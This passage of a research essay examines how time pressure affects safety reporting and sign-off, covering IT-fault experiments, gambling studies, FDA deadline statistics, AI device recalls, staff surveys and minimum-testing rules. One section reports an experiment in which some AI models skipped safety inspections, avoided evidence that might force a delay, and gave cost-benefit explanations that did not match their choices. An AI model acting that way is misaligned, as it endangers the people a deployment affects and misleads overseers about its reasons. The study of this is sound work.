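*Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects* (Park, 2007) describes an earlier version of the study. Participants imagined working on a software project with a serious fault in one of its two main parts. Their employer had promised a key customer that the system would be running by a certain time. The researchers used four versions of the story, varying how urgent the situation was and whether an outside vendor or the participants' own company had caused the fault.

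The researchers assumed that a person who discovers a fault first judges whether someone ought to report it, then whether they are responsible for reporting it themselves, and then how willing they are to do so. They found that urgency increased willingness to report only indirectly, through the two earlier judgements. Park had predicted this because people tend to put off problems whose consequences seem distant. Park and colleagues suggest that managers should emphasise how little time remains to correct defects before delivery.

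The advice applies best while there is still time for a repair. Just before a launch, a report may lead only to a cancellation, which is much less welcome. Participants also had a definite fault to report, while staff who say a trial is too short often do not. The researchers measured how willing people said they were to report a fault in an imagined job, where they had no angry manager to fear.

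Participants were more willing to report a fault when an outside vendor had caused it, provided the vendor could not hide it completely. People who have to report their own team's mistake may therefore need more protection. *The Effect of IT Failure Impact and Personal Morality*, a related experiment, found that people who expected a failure to do more damage felt more strongly that someone ought to report the problem.

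A warning given to a supervisor may go no further. In *Will They Report It?*, Sajeev and Crnkovic repeated part of an experiment by Keil, using 37 participants, mainly from Europe and Asia. The participants said they were highly likely to tell their immediate supervisor about a serious problem, but were undecided about going higher if the supervisor ignored them. Those with work experience gave similar answers to those without. The warning about Challenger similarly failed to get from Marshall's managers to the head of the shuttle programme.

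A warning also has to persuade the person who receives it. *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* tested this with another role-play, in which decision makers were willing to scale back a troubled project if they thought the warning was relevant. Relevance is hard to establish after a short trial, because a manager can dismiss a concern about missing tests as irrelevant to the results in hand.

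### Choosing between gambles in four seconds

In *Tempus Fugit*, Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2011) studied time pressure alone, outside any organisation. They had 176 students at the University of Amsterdam choose between gambles for real money. Some had up to a minute for each choice and typically took about six seconds. Others had four seconds and typically took a little over two.

When the students could only win money, time pressure made no difference. If the gamble and the sure amount had the same average value, both groups chose the sure amount about three-quarters of the time. When the students could only lose, time pressure made them more cautious. In choices such as losing €10 for certain or taking a 50% chance of losing €20, they took the certain loss 60% of the time under pressure and 47% of the time without it.

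Time pressure had a different effect when only one gamble offered a chance of a gain. One option might be a 40% chance of losing €14 and a 60% chance of losing €5, an average loss of €8.60. The other might be an 80% chance of losing €14 and a 20% chance of winning €4, an average loss of €10.40. Students under pressure chose gambles like the second about 25 percentage points more often, despite the larger average loss. Kocher and colleagues suggest that people in a hurry focus on the chance of at least breaking even.

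Half of the students also saw the average value of each gamble. Without time pressure, this information reduced how often students chose the worse gamble from 28% to 10%. Under pressure the drop was only from 47% to 41%, though the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. A written estimate of the expected loss might therefore help a leader who is tempted to gamble, particularly if it arrives before the final rush.

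Kocher and colleagues published the work in 2013, reporting two experiments that showed the same pattern. But in four later experiments by another group, people who had to choose quickly took more risks with losses, not fewer. That group compared hurried people with people who had to wait before choosing, whereas the Amsterdam students could answer as soon as they liked. This difference in design may explain part of the conflict, but the effect of time pressure on attitudes to losses remains unsettled.

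Even a settled result would be hard to apply to a sign-off. A leader may see delay as a certain loss and release as a gamble that could lose much more. The Amsterdam results suggest that time pressure would then favour delay. But a leader who sees release as the only chance of coming out ahead may be more willing to gamble under pressure. People in the experiment also knew the exact odds and had seconds to decide, while a signatory usually has hours or days and does not know the odds.

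### AI models that can inspect the evidence before deploying

Experimenters can also give a decision to AI models and repeat it many times with small changes. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026), a preprint published in September, tested whether four models would look for evidence of a problem before deploying an AI system. In one scenario, the model played a clinical director responsible for an emergency triage assistant and could either inspect a safety report first or deploy the assistant immediately.

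A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and a delay or cancellation earned nothing. Tafveez built 900 scenarios by varying the field of work, the probability and severity of a problem, the cost of inspection, and whether the evidence was a named report or scattered records. Each model faced each scenario five times. If it inspected the evidence, it learned what was wrong and chose whether to halt, proceed or partly fix the problem.

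The table shows how often each model inspected. The cost figures come from a separate set of 50 scenarios, and the rest come from the 300 main scenarios that offered a named report.

| Model | Overall | Severity: negligible to high | Stated probability: 10% to 70% | Cost: free to 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 85% to nearly 100% | Nearly 100% throughout | 100% to 72% |
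| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 51% to 98% | 60% to 81% | 100% to 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 39% to nearly 100% | 60% to 74% | 100% to 33% |
| o3 | 48% | 15% to 89% | 40% to 53% | 100% to 18% |

Refusing to spend points on inspection was not always a mistake. If any problem would cause a failure after launch, inspection lets the model avoid a loss of 150 points, so its value is 150 points times the probability of a problem. That is 15 points at a probability of 10%, 60 points at 40% and 105 points at 70%. To maximize its expected score, a model should refuse to spend 60 points on inspection at 10% but spend them at 70%. Inspection would be worth even less if the problem were negligible.

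The models' weak response to probability is harder to defend. Raising the probability from 10% to 70% makes inspection seven times as valuable in this calculation, but no model's inspection rate rose by more than 21 percentage points. Yet the models' explanations relied heavily on weighing expected costs and benefits. In a follow-up test, Tafveez took cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had declined to inspect and raised the stated probability to 70%. More than 90% of the model's new explanations mentioned the higher probability, but its decision changed in only 30% of cases.

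The scoring also leaves out most of the harm to other people. The decision maker loses 150 points if the triage assistant fails, however many patients it injures. A model that maximises its score can therefore inspect less than patients would want, like the firm in the earlier worked example that bore only a fifth of the harm.

Tafveez also tested whether models avoid evidence because it might oblige them to fix something. In one version, the model had to address any problem it found, which might delay or cancel the project. When inspection was free, this rule cut o3's inspection rate from 100% to 40% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's to 90%, while the other two models still inspected every time. When Tafveez kept the duty to fix problems but removed the mention of delay or cancellation, the rates rose to 86% and 96%. The possible delay or cancellation had therefore deterred o3 more than the duty itself.

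In other cases, adding the duty to fix problems and the threat of delay increased inspection. When models lost 60 points for inspecting, GPT-5.5's inspection rate rose from 33% to 55% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 72% to 96%. Tafveez suggests the rule may have made inspection seem like standard procedure instead of an optional use of points, but the experiment did not test that explanation separately.

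When an inspection revealed a serious problem, the models usually halted the deployment. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in every such case, GPT-5.5 in 94% and o3 in 88%. Half of the scenarios called for a halt, so a model that inspected every case and always responded correctly would halt 50% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest overall halt rate and the closest to that figure, at 53% of the cases it inspected.

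Tafveez cautions that the separate set of 50 scenarios deliberately included cases in which models had seemed reluctant to inspect, so its rates do not estimate how often models would skip inspection in general. The severity measure also mixed the amount of harm with legal risk, because the most severe problem involved bias against a protected group. The experiment recorded choices and explanations, which cannot establish a model's underlying motives.

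The test also made the decision unusually easy to recognise, because each prompt offered the model an inspection and stated its cost. In practice, an AI system might have to notice for itself that evidence was missing. Tafveez warns that models may behave differently in more natural settings. The only pressure came from the points for deploying, so the results do not show what a model would do if an executive told it to approve a release.

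### Where the findings agree and where they conflict

The models sought costly evidence less often, and Tafveez cites studies in behavioural economics that found people also sometimes avoid information if it would be costly or create unwanted obligations. The agreement is only partial, because most of the models did not avoid evidence just because it would oblige them to fix a problem. For organisations, both sets of results suggest that staff are more likely to carry out a safety check if it is already paid for and part of the normal procedure.

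Experiments on obedience support Armstrong's finding that a role can change what people are prepared to do. He describes a study by Hofling and colleagues in which an unknown doctor telephoned nurses at work and ordered them to give a patient an unauthorised drug, which was actually a harmless placebo. The dose was twice the amount listed on the box, and hospital policy forbade telephone orders. Of the 22 nurses, 95% obeyed. When the researchers described the situation to 33 other nurses and student nurses, 94% said they would refuse.

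This study is closer to an override than the Panalba exercise is, because the nurses were doing their real jobs and believed the order was genuine. It is also a reason to be cautious about the experiments on reporting software faults. If people overestimate their willingness to resist authority, some who say they would report a fault may stay silent when a real manager wants to launch.

The experiments give conflicting evidence on whether it helps to show decision makers the likely harm. The AI models responded strongly to the severity of the harm. Armstrong's boards ignored the estimated losses to customers unless he also told them to consider those customers or gave customers a representative. In Armstrong's account of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, almost everyone gave what they believed was the maximum electric shock when they received no response from the victim. About a third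 stopped when they could hear the victim, and two-thirds stopped when the victim was in the same room. A person signing off a device usually works far from the people it may injure, and may know of them only through an estimate in a report.

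## Deadline statistics and staff surveys

Researchers can compare products that a regulator approved just before a review deadline with similar products that it approved at other times. If rushing does harm, the products approved just before the deadline should cause more problems later. An inquiry into a failure cannot make this comparison because it leaves out the approvals that turned out well.

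Most of this research concerns drug approvals by the FDA. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the cost of reviewing their applications, and in return the FDA has aimed to decide most of them by a set date. Drugs for serious conditions, or drugs that promise a significant improvement, can get a six-month "priority" review. The rest get ten months, down from the original twelve. A drug is no longer approved automatically if the FDA misses the date, as it could have been in Frances Kelsey's time.

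The company finishes its main trials before the deadline period begins, so the deadline limits the time for studying the results rather than the length of the trials. These statistics are therefore much more useful for understanding hurried reading of evidence than for understanding what happens when a trial is too short.

### Drugs approved in the last two months

*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the two months before the deadline with drugs approved earlier or later, and reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of a withdrawal are the number of drugs withdrawn divided by the number that stayed on sale, and the odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's.

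The ratio was 5.5 for safety withdrawals (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). It was 4.4 (1.2 to 20.5) for a new boxed warning, the strongest kind the FDA puts on a label, and 3.3 (1.5 to 7.5) for a manufacturer's decision to stop selling the drug in one or more of its forms. The intervals are wide because few drugs had these outcomes, which also limited adjustment for differences between the drugs.

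The FDA quickly published its own count. According to CTV News, the agency's drug chief, Janet Woodcock, said, "FDA won't approve a drug if we are not ready." Carpenter and colleagues rechecked their figures and stood by the finding. They later corrected some of their data, so the original ratios are provisional, but Carpenter and other colleagues reported the same pattern in 2012.

The table compares the early figures, as reported by KFF Health News in *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines…*, with FDA data on drugs approved up to 2005. The last row combines the FDA's two lists and counts each drug once.

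| Count | Approved near the deadline | Approved at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter and colleagues: withdrawn or given a new boxed warning | 14 of 97 (14%) | 7 of 216 (3%) |
| FDA: withdrawn | 5 of 88 (5.7%) | 6 of 226 (2.7%) |
| FDA: given a new boxed warning | 10 of 88 (11.4%) | 19 of 226 (8.4%) |
| FDA: either | 13 of 88 (15%) | 23 of 226 (10%) |

The two sides nearly agree on the number of problems among the deadline drugs, but the FDA counted more than three times as many among the others. At least seven of the FDA's 23 were antidepressants and antipsychotics whose warnings applied to a whole class of drugs, and a longer review of one application would hardly have prevented those. However, the deadline group includes similar cases, such as Avandia and Actos, two related diabetes drugs that received new boxed warnings on the same day in 2007.

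The FDA stressed that neither difference it found was statistically significant (P = 0.19 for withdrawals and 0.395 for warnings). But there were so few withdrawals that, even if deadline approvals doubled the risk of withdrawal, data of this size would show a significant difference less than one time in five. The agency's counts give an odds ratio of about 2.2 for withdrawals, with an interval from roughly 0.7 to 7.4. That interval includes both 1, which would mean no effect, and the 5.5 that the agency was disputing.

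### Rushed reviews or difficult drugs

Even a real difference would not prove that haste caused it, because the drugs approved near the deadline are not a random sample. Reviewers may finish the easy cases early and spend all the available time on the hard ones.

Suppose the FDA approves 200 straightforward drugs, 2% of which later cause safety problems, and 100 difficult ones, 8% of which do. Reviewers approve half of the straightforward drugs early and all the other drugs just before the deadline. Safety problems then occur with 2% of the drugs approved early and 5% of those approved just before the deadline, even though no review was rushed.

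If difficulty were the whole explanation, drugs that missed the deadline and went through further rounds of review should do at least as badly. Four of the six withdrawn drugs that the FDA placed outside the deadline group had needed more than one round. Duract, a painkiller, took nearly 28 months and three rounds, and its maker withdrew it 11 months after approval. But the FDA's table does not give the total number of drugs that needed several rounds, so their withdrawal rate cannot be calculated from it.

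Carpenter himself told reporters that no single case could show that two more months would have made the difference. How much a reviewer could have learned in that time depends on whether the warning signs were already in the file, and FDA officials later argued that they usually were not. In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) tested whether easily measured pre-approval facts predicted these outcomes, and found that closeness to the deadline did not. They concluded that reviewers might not have been able to avoid these events with the data available at the time.

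Priority drugs had more safety problems in their study. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, the officials attributed this to doctors reasonably accepting more risk in a drug for a serious illness. If the officials are right that the files held no warning, more time to read them would do little to prevent such harms, and the remedy would be longer or larger trials, or closer monitoring after release.

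An earlier paper, *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, also found no general decline in safety. Drugs approved before and after the 1992 law did not differ significantly in how often they received boxed warnings. This is a weaker test of the deadline itself because the fees also paid for more reviewers, who could have improved most reviews while the last-minute ones got worse, leaving the average unchanged.

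The strongest independent support for Carpenter's finding came in 2017 from Nicholas Downing and colleagues. They followed 222 new drugs, approved from 2001 to 2010, until February 2017 (Healio, 2017). Just under a quarter were approved near the deadline. About a third of all the drugs had at least one safety event, meaning a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or an FDA safety communication. For half of the drugs with an event, the first came more than four years after approval.

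Near-deadline drugs had 1.9 times as many events (95% interval 1.19 to 3.05), after adjustment for drug type, disease, approval type and review length. Drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest. So a fast review was not a bad sign in itself, perhaps because reviewers move quickly when the evidence is clear. Difficult applications could still explain the near-deadline result, since the adjustments do not account for how hard reviewers found the decision.

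Downing's result conflicts with the one FDA officials published the same year. This may be partly because Downing also counted safety communications, which made up nearly half of his events, while the officials left them out. FDA staff also wrote much of the research that found no deadline effect. Clark Nardinelli, one of the officials behind the 2017 study, also worked on the boxed-warning comparison and on a 2008 letter challenging Carpenter. The agency had an interest in these results, though that doesn't make them wrong.

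### The rush before December ends

Regulators also hurry when no rule requires them to. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, a 2020 working paper by Cohen, Gurun and Li that was published in a journal in 2021, examined more than 8,000 drug approvals in the United States, Europe, China, Japan and South Korea, some going back to 1980. December accounted for 15% of American approvals and 21% of those elsewhere, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly across the year. Approvals also bunched in the last ten days of each month.

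Approvals also rose before holidays, but only in countries that celebrate them. American approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving, while European and Asian approvals did not. Approvals in the Asian countries rose before Lunar New Year. Official targets cannot easily explain this, since they run from the date of each application and differ between countries. The FDA's reporting year ends in September, so an annual quota would not produce a surge in December either. Cohen and colleagues think that reviewers want to finish pending work before a natural break.

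They then counted reports of adverse effects, which doctors, patients and manufacturers submit after a drug goes on sale. Among drugs for the same disease approved in the same year, those approved in December had about 20% more reports. The European estimate was statistically significant, but the American one was borderline after controlling for disease and approval year. Drugs approved late in the month had about 24% more reports in the United States and 8% more in Europe.

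A drug can collect more reports just because more people take it. Cohen and colleagues therefore added measures of market size for the American drugs, and the pattern remained. They also tested several other explanations:

- Reviewers might save complicated drugs for the end of the year, but December drugs were no more novel in their chemistry or biological target.
- Companies might time weak applications to reach a busy reviewer. Yet American drugs whose applications were due for a decision in December had no more reports than others. The excess belonged to drugs that actually got their approval that month.
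- When December's share of the year's approvals was 9 percentage points higher, each December drug had about 10% more reports in the United States.

This makes hurried review more plausible than it is in Carpenter's data, because a holiday has nothing to do with how hard a drug is to judge. It isn't proof, because the tests of novelty may miss what makes an application hard to review, and a reviewer who has struggled with a hard one since spring may also want to finish it before Christmas. The database also omits rejection dates, so nobody can tell whether reviewers rush rejections too.

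A hurried reviewer may get a drug's dose, permitted uses or label warnings wrong, even if a careful reviewer would also have approved the drug. On that assumption, Cohen and colleagues estimated the harm from December approvals. They multiplied an average of 77 drugs a year by about 1,200 reports per drug and a 20% excess, which gives roughly 18,500 extra reports. In American data, 7.6% of reports involve a death, so the estimate comes to about 1,400 deaths a year. Other assumptions took it as high as 9,000.

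These figures are uncertain because a report that someone died after taking a drug does not establish that the drug caused the death, and many harms go unreported. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure the benefits to patients who got a drug sooner. They also acknowledge that laxer review might be an improvement if regulators are generally too cautious, as critics of the FDA argue, but that would be a reason to relax the standard all year. They suggest reviewing drugs approved in the rush again in January, before the drugs go on sale.

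### Early recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices that use AI are a closer parallel to a short trial, because many reach the market with no reported clinical testing. Nearly all enter the US market through the 510(k) route, which does not require prospective tests on people.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI-enabled medical devices to the FDA's recall records. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), often more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general.

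The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). This figure is adjusted for manufacturer type, medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020. Devices from publicly listed companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall of those from private companies (2.4 to 14.6). Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push listed companies to launch sooner, but they measured no launch dates or deadlines. Listed companies may also sell more units, giving users more chances to notice a fault, or have better systems for issuing recalls.

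The missing validation has other possible interpretations too. A company may have tested a device without describing the test in the public summary. Companies that skip clinical tests may also be careless about design and manufacturing, in which case testing alone would not have prevented the recalls. When Healthcare Brew (2025) asked about the study, the US health department said it could not confirm the numbers.

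In a later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) found a weaker link. They followed 903 devices. Manufacturers recalled 43 of them, half within 458 days of authorisation. At any given time, devices with missing information about clinical studies were 1.39 times as likely to face a recall as devices with published studies. The 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference. Ren and colleagues nonetheless describe missing information as associated with more recalls.

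Both studies treat a recall as a sign of failure, but some recalls show that a manufacturer is looking for faults, and a dangerous device that nobody checks may never be recalled. Lee and colleagues also had no record of software updates that fixed faults without being labelled recalls.

### What people who sign say about pressure

None of these statistics records what the reviewer thought on the day. Researchers can ask about this in surveys, and they have surveyed people in three occupations who approve work that others depend on.

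The US health department's inspector general surveyed FDA drug reviewers in 2002 for a 2003 report. One of the most striking results became public only in 2004, after advocacy groups requested the full survey under freedom of information law. In 2016, Boeing surveyed its "authorized representatives". Boeing pays these employees, but they check and approve aircraft designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. A House of Representatives committee published the results in 2020 in its report on the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft had crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

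Auditors check companies' accounts, usually within a fixed budget of hours. An auditor who records an unfinished step as complete has made a "premature sign-off". John Rhode asked American auditors about this practice in a 1978 survey for a professional commission. Coram, Ng and Woodliff asked Australian auditors in 2003 about a wider set of shortcuts, such as dropping awkward items from a sample.

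| Who answered | What the survey asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FDA reviewers, 2002 (almost 400 replies) | Whether they "have been pressured to approve or recommend approval" despite reservations about a drug's safety, efficacy or quality | 18% yes |
| FDA reviewers, 2002 | Whether six months is enough for a priority review | 58% no |
| FDA reviewers with at least five years' service, 2002 | Whether the process had become better or worse at allowing in-depth, scientific reviews | 40% worse |
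| Boeing's authorized representatives, 2016 | Whether they had perceived potential "undue pressure" | 39% yes |
| Boeing's authorized representatives, 2016 | Whether they worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure | 29% yes |
| American auditors, 1978 | Whether they had signed off a required step without completing it or noting the omission | About 58% yes |
| Australian auditors, 2003 | Whether they had taken shortcuts that reduce the quality of an audit | 63% at least sometimes |

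The wording of the questions greatly affects what the answers show. The question about pressure on FDA reviewers set no time limit, so someone pressured by a manager once in 20 years counts the same as someone who faces it every month. The answers also don't show whether the reviewer gave in or whether the drug proved harmful. Boeing's "potential" undue pressure could include anything from a direct threat to an impatient email. The auditors' questions were about what people did, so the answers are the best evidence here that time pressure can lead to a false signature, although a false record of one step is less serious than a false conclusion about the whole company.

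Survey results also depend on who replies. About half of the FDA reviewers returned the questionnaire. If none of the others had ever felt such pressure, the true figure would be about 9%, and if all of them had, it would be about 59%. Neither extreme is likely, but the true figure cannot be determined from the survey alone. The Boeing staff had an additional reason to be cautious because their employer was asking the questions. If some of the 29% who feared the consequences of reporting pressure also hid it in the survey, the 39% figure is too low.

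There is a way to protect people who admit to something embarrassing. Each person privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. Nobody can then know what a particular "yes" means. If a share π of the group did the thing in question, the expected share of "yes" answers is

½ + ½π

If 65% answer "yes", π is about 30%. Accounting researchers have used such methods to study premature sign-off. The estimates are less precise because half of the answers carry no information, and respondents still have to trust the procedure.

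No comparable survey of staff at the leading AI companies appears to exist. Journalists have interviewed some employees, but not a representative sample, so it is impossible to say whether the proportion of AI testers who feel pushed to approve a model is closer to 5% or 50%. A useful survey would ask about a specific release, separate testers from other staff, and ask whether they wanted more time and whether they told anyone.

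### Felt pressure and later harm

The FDA is the only one of these organisations with both deadline statistics and a staff survey from roughly the same period. Most of its reviewers thought six months was too short for a priority review, and priority drugs later had more safety problems. The short reviews could be the cause, but FDA officials offered another explanation that also fits, which is that priority drugs treat graver diseases. The survey makes hurried review a more credible explanation for the surge of problems near the deadline. It shows that many reviewers felt short of time, though not which drugs they had in mind.

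The units also differ, because the surveys are of people and the statistics are of products. A team of reviewers works on each drug, so pressure on 18% of reviewers could have affected far more or far less than 18% of approvals.

The Boeing survey has no matching statistics. The representatives who reported pressure worked on many kinds of aircraft, most of which have not crashed, so pressure on this scale is not enough to cause a disaster. The House committee had more specific evidence about the 737 MAX. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the flight-control software later involved in both crashes activated unexpectedly, and the pilot considered the result catastrophic. Several authorized representatives knew this, but the committee found no sign that they told the FAA. The survey cannot show whether these representatives kept quiet because of pressure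 or because they thought the problem was solved.

Shortcuts can be widespread and still leave little trace, as in auditing. Most companies' accounts contain no serious error, so an auditor who skips a test is usually not caught. Statistics on failed audits would leave out nearly all of these cases, just as recall records leave out untested devices that happen to work.

To connect deadline statistics with staff surveys, an organisation would have to ask each person who signs off a product whether they wanted more time, and seal the answer before anyone knows how the product performs. Researchers could then compare later failures between products whose reviewers wanted more time and products whose reviewers did not. They would still need to account for the difficulty of each case, but would no longer have to guess from the dates which decisions were rushed.

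## Rules on test length and independent sign-off in aviation, medicine and engineering

The FDA's review deadlines limit how long officials may spend on an application, while other rules set the minimum testing a developer must do. Regulators write these minimums years before any particular launch, so a manager who wants less testing has to seek an exemption.

### Flight hours for a new aircraft

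Before the FAA certifies most new types of aircraft, US law requires at least 150 hours of flights to test how reliably the aircraft and its equipment work. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) raises this to 300 hours if the aircraft has a type of turbine engine that no certified aircraft has used before. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *21.A.35 Flight Tests* gives the same figures. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Aircraft proving tests*, a type that is new to airline service also needs at least 100 hours of proving tests.

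The test flights aim to provide "reasonable assurance" of reliability, which a training quiz from ARSA (2025), a trade association for aircraft repair companies, contrasts with "technical certainty". By the rule of three, 150 hours without a failure show only that the aircraft fails less than about once in 50 hours, and 300 hours show less than about once in 100. Both limits are far above the airliner target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The flights are meant to find faults that would otherwise appear very early in an aircraft's life.

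In 2011 the FAA extended the rule to small turbine aircraft but still exempted small piston ones. It explained that it had exempted aircraft of 6,000 pounds or less since 1950, when most were simple machines with one piston engine, but that by the 2000s manufacturers were building jets below that weight. One of these jets, the Eclipse EA-500, had a new engine and would have needed 300 hours of testing if the rule had covered it. Its maker volunteered for 200 and flew half of those after certification. According to the FAA's *Function and Reliability Flight Testing for Turbine-Powered Airplanes* (2011), reviewers later examined 85 reports of problems in service and attributed most of them to poor reliability.

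The FAA estimated that the flights would cost about $317,000 for a typical new design, or $634,000 with a new engine. It compared this with a fault in the Eclipse's instruments for measuring airspeed and the angle of the wings to the air. That fault cost $2.5 million across the US fleet. The agency thought compulsory flights would have had at least a 70% chance of finding it, which gave them an expected benefit of about $1.8 million. On these figures, the flights are worth their cost if they have more than a 13% chance of finding such a fault, or 25% with a new engine. But the FAA based its estimate of the benefit on a single troubled aircraft, and most new designs may have fewer faults to find.

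Cessna objected that the flights would probably reveal nothing new about a simple, proven aircraft with a reliable turbine engine. It wanted the requirement to depend on how many complex systems an aircraft had. The FAA accepted that complexity might be an appropriate criterion, but thought agreeing on a definition would be difficult and delay the rule. The fixed requirement wastes some money on simple aircraft, but manufacturers cannot dispute it again as each launch approaches.

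### Patient numbers for a long-term medicine

ICH, a body through which drug regulators and companies agree common rules, set a minimum amount of testing for drugs taken for more than six months to treat conditions that are not life-threatening. Its *Population Exposure* (1995) calls for about 1,500 people to receive such a drug before approval. Of these, 300 to 600 should take it for six months and 100 for at least a year.

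ICH's evidence suggested that most side effects first appear in the first few months and are most frequent then. The six-month group is large enough to show whether common side effects become more or less frequent, and to reveal delayed ones that affect roughly 0.5% to 5% of patients. The two-month rule for covid vaccines was also based partly on when earlier harms had appeared. ICH chose 100 patients for the full year partly for practical reasons. If none of them has a serious reaction, the true rate of serious reactions over the year is probably no higher than 3%.

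The table shows the chance that at least one patient in a trial of the minimum size would have a given side effect.

| True rate | Appears within weeks (1,500 patients) | Appears in month six (300 patients) | Appears in month twelve (100 patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 30 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | Nearly 100% | 95% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% | 26% | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14% | 3% | 1% |

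A company that stops following all its patients after one year will miss every side effect that starts in the second year. If such an effect affects 1 patient in 1,000 and a million people take the drug, it will harm 1,000 of them. ICH acknowledges part of this limit and does not expect trials to measure side effects that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000.

Doctors may also see a case without recognising the drug as the cause. Suppose 1% of similar patients would have a heart attack within six months without the drug. Among 300 patients, doctors would expect three heart attacks, or six if the drug doubled the risk, and chance alone could explain the extra three. A comparison group would help, but ICH notes that longer studies often lack one.

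ICH allows exceptions. A company may need more patients or a longer trial if animal studies or related drugs suggest a late harm, if the benefit is small, or if most of the people treated would have stayed healthy without the drug. A smaller trial may be acceptable if few people have the disease.

Companies have not always reached these numbers. Medical Xpress (2013) reported a study of new medicines, 84 of them for long-term use. Companies had tested 69 of the 84 in at least 300 patients for six months, and 67 in at least 100 patients for a year. Some of the others may have qualified for an exception. The researchers concluded that too few patients were studied before marketing to judge long-term safety.

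Regulators also differed on when a company had to meet the one-year minimum. The United States and Japan required one-year results before approving a drug, but the European Community let companies submit them after approval.

### Past operation as proof that software is safe

Engineers often want to reuse software that has already run for years. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, lets them offer this past use as evidence. The standard grades each safety function, such as closing a valve when a tank overheats, from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) calculates how many hours without a failure would support each level for a function that runs continuously.

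| Level | Permitted failures | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time on one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Under 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | Under 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | Under 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | Under 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,000 years |

Widely used software can reach some of these totals quickly. For example, 10,000 copies running day and night would accumulate 30 million hours in about four months.

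These hours are a less strict minimum than they appear, because the standard sets failure rates for the whole safety function, including the hardware, and gives no explicit figure for the software alone. For software, it recommends development methods. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, argue that the software must still meet a target derived from that of the whole function. They knew of very few cases in which anyone had shown an assessor that software met such a target.

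Ladkin and Littlewood also describe developers who want to "put in the numbers" from past use and claim a safety integrity level (SIL). In their example, a client has records of about 100 million hours without a failure on an operating system, over three times the total for SIL 3. The calculation is valid only if the software will receive the same mix of inputs in its new use and if somebody noticed every past failure. Ladkin and Littlewood see no practical way to meet the first condition, because an operating system is unlikely to receive exactly the same sequence of inputs twice between starting up and shutting down.

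A small difference between the old use and the new one can cause software to fail. For example, some software has a hidden maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job, and an input that never occurred in the old application might switch this mode on in the new one. In one case, a developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS signals, but the software soon stopped working properly after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

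The method suits simpler systems better. Some nuclear protection systems, for example, reset to the same starting state after each use, so each use is a separate test. The rules have also become more restrictive. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), a supplement on reusing software, covers claims based on past use only for SIL 1 and SIL 2. A new edition of the main guidance, IEC's *Functional safety…* (2026), revises the advice on such claims. It was still listed as in development when voting closed on 13 November 2026.

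### Safety cases

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must support each part of the argument with evidence, but it sets no minimum number of test hours or patients. For example, if a company claims that its delivery drone is safe in winter but has cut the icing tests, that claim has no support, and the company must supply other evidence or restrict the drone to warmer weather.

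Britain required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended them because the companies running the platforms knew more about each platform's hazards than anyone writing a general rule.

A developer can also write a safety case to justify a decision it has already made. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for over 30 years. They left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and missed the one that probably caused the fire.

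Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that the method itself creates this danger, because people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She recommends that they look for ways it could be unsafe instead.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have the people who operate the equipment write more of them. Other supporters want each safety case to list and answer the strongest doubts about each claim, and want an independent reviewer to look for more. They can also point out that fixed minimums are open to abuse, since a manufacturer could fly its 150 hours in easy conditions. Even a bad safety case leaves a written argument that someone can check, which is how Haddon-Cave could show what the Nimrod safety case had left out.

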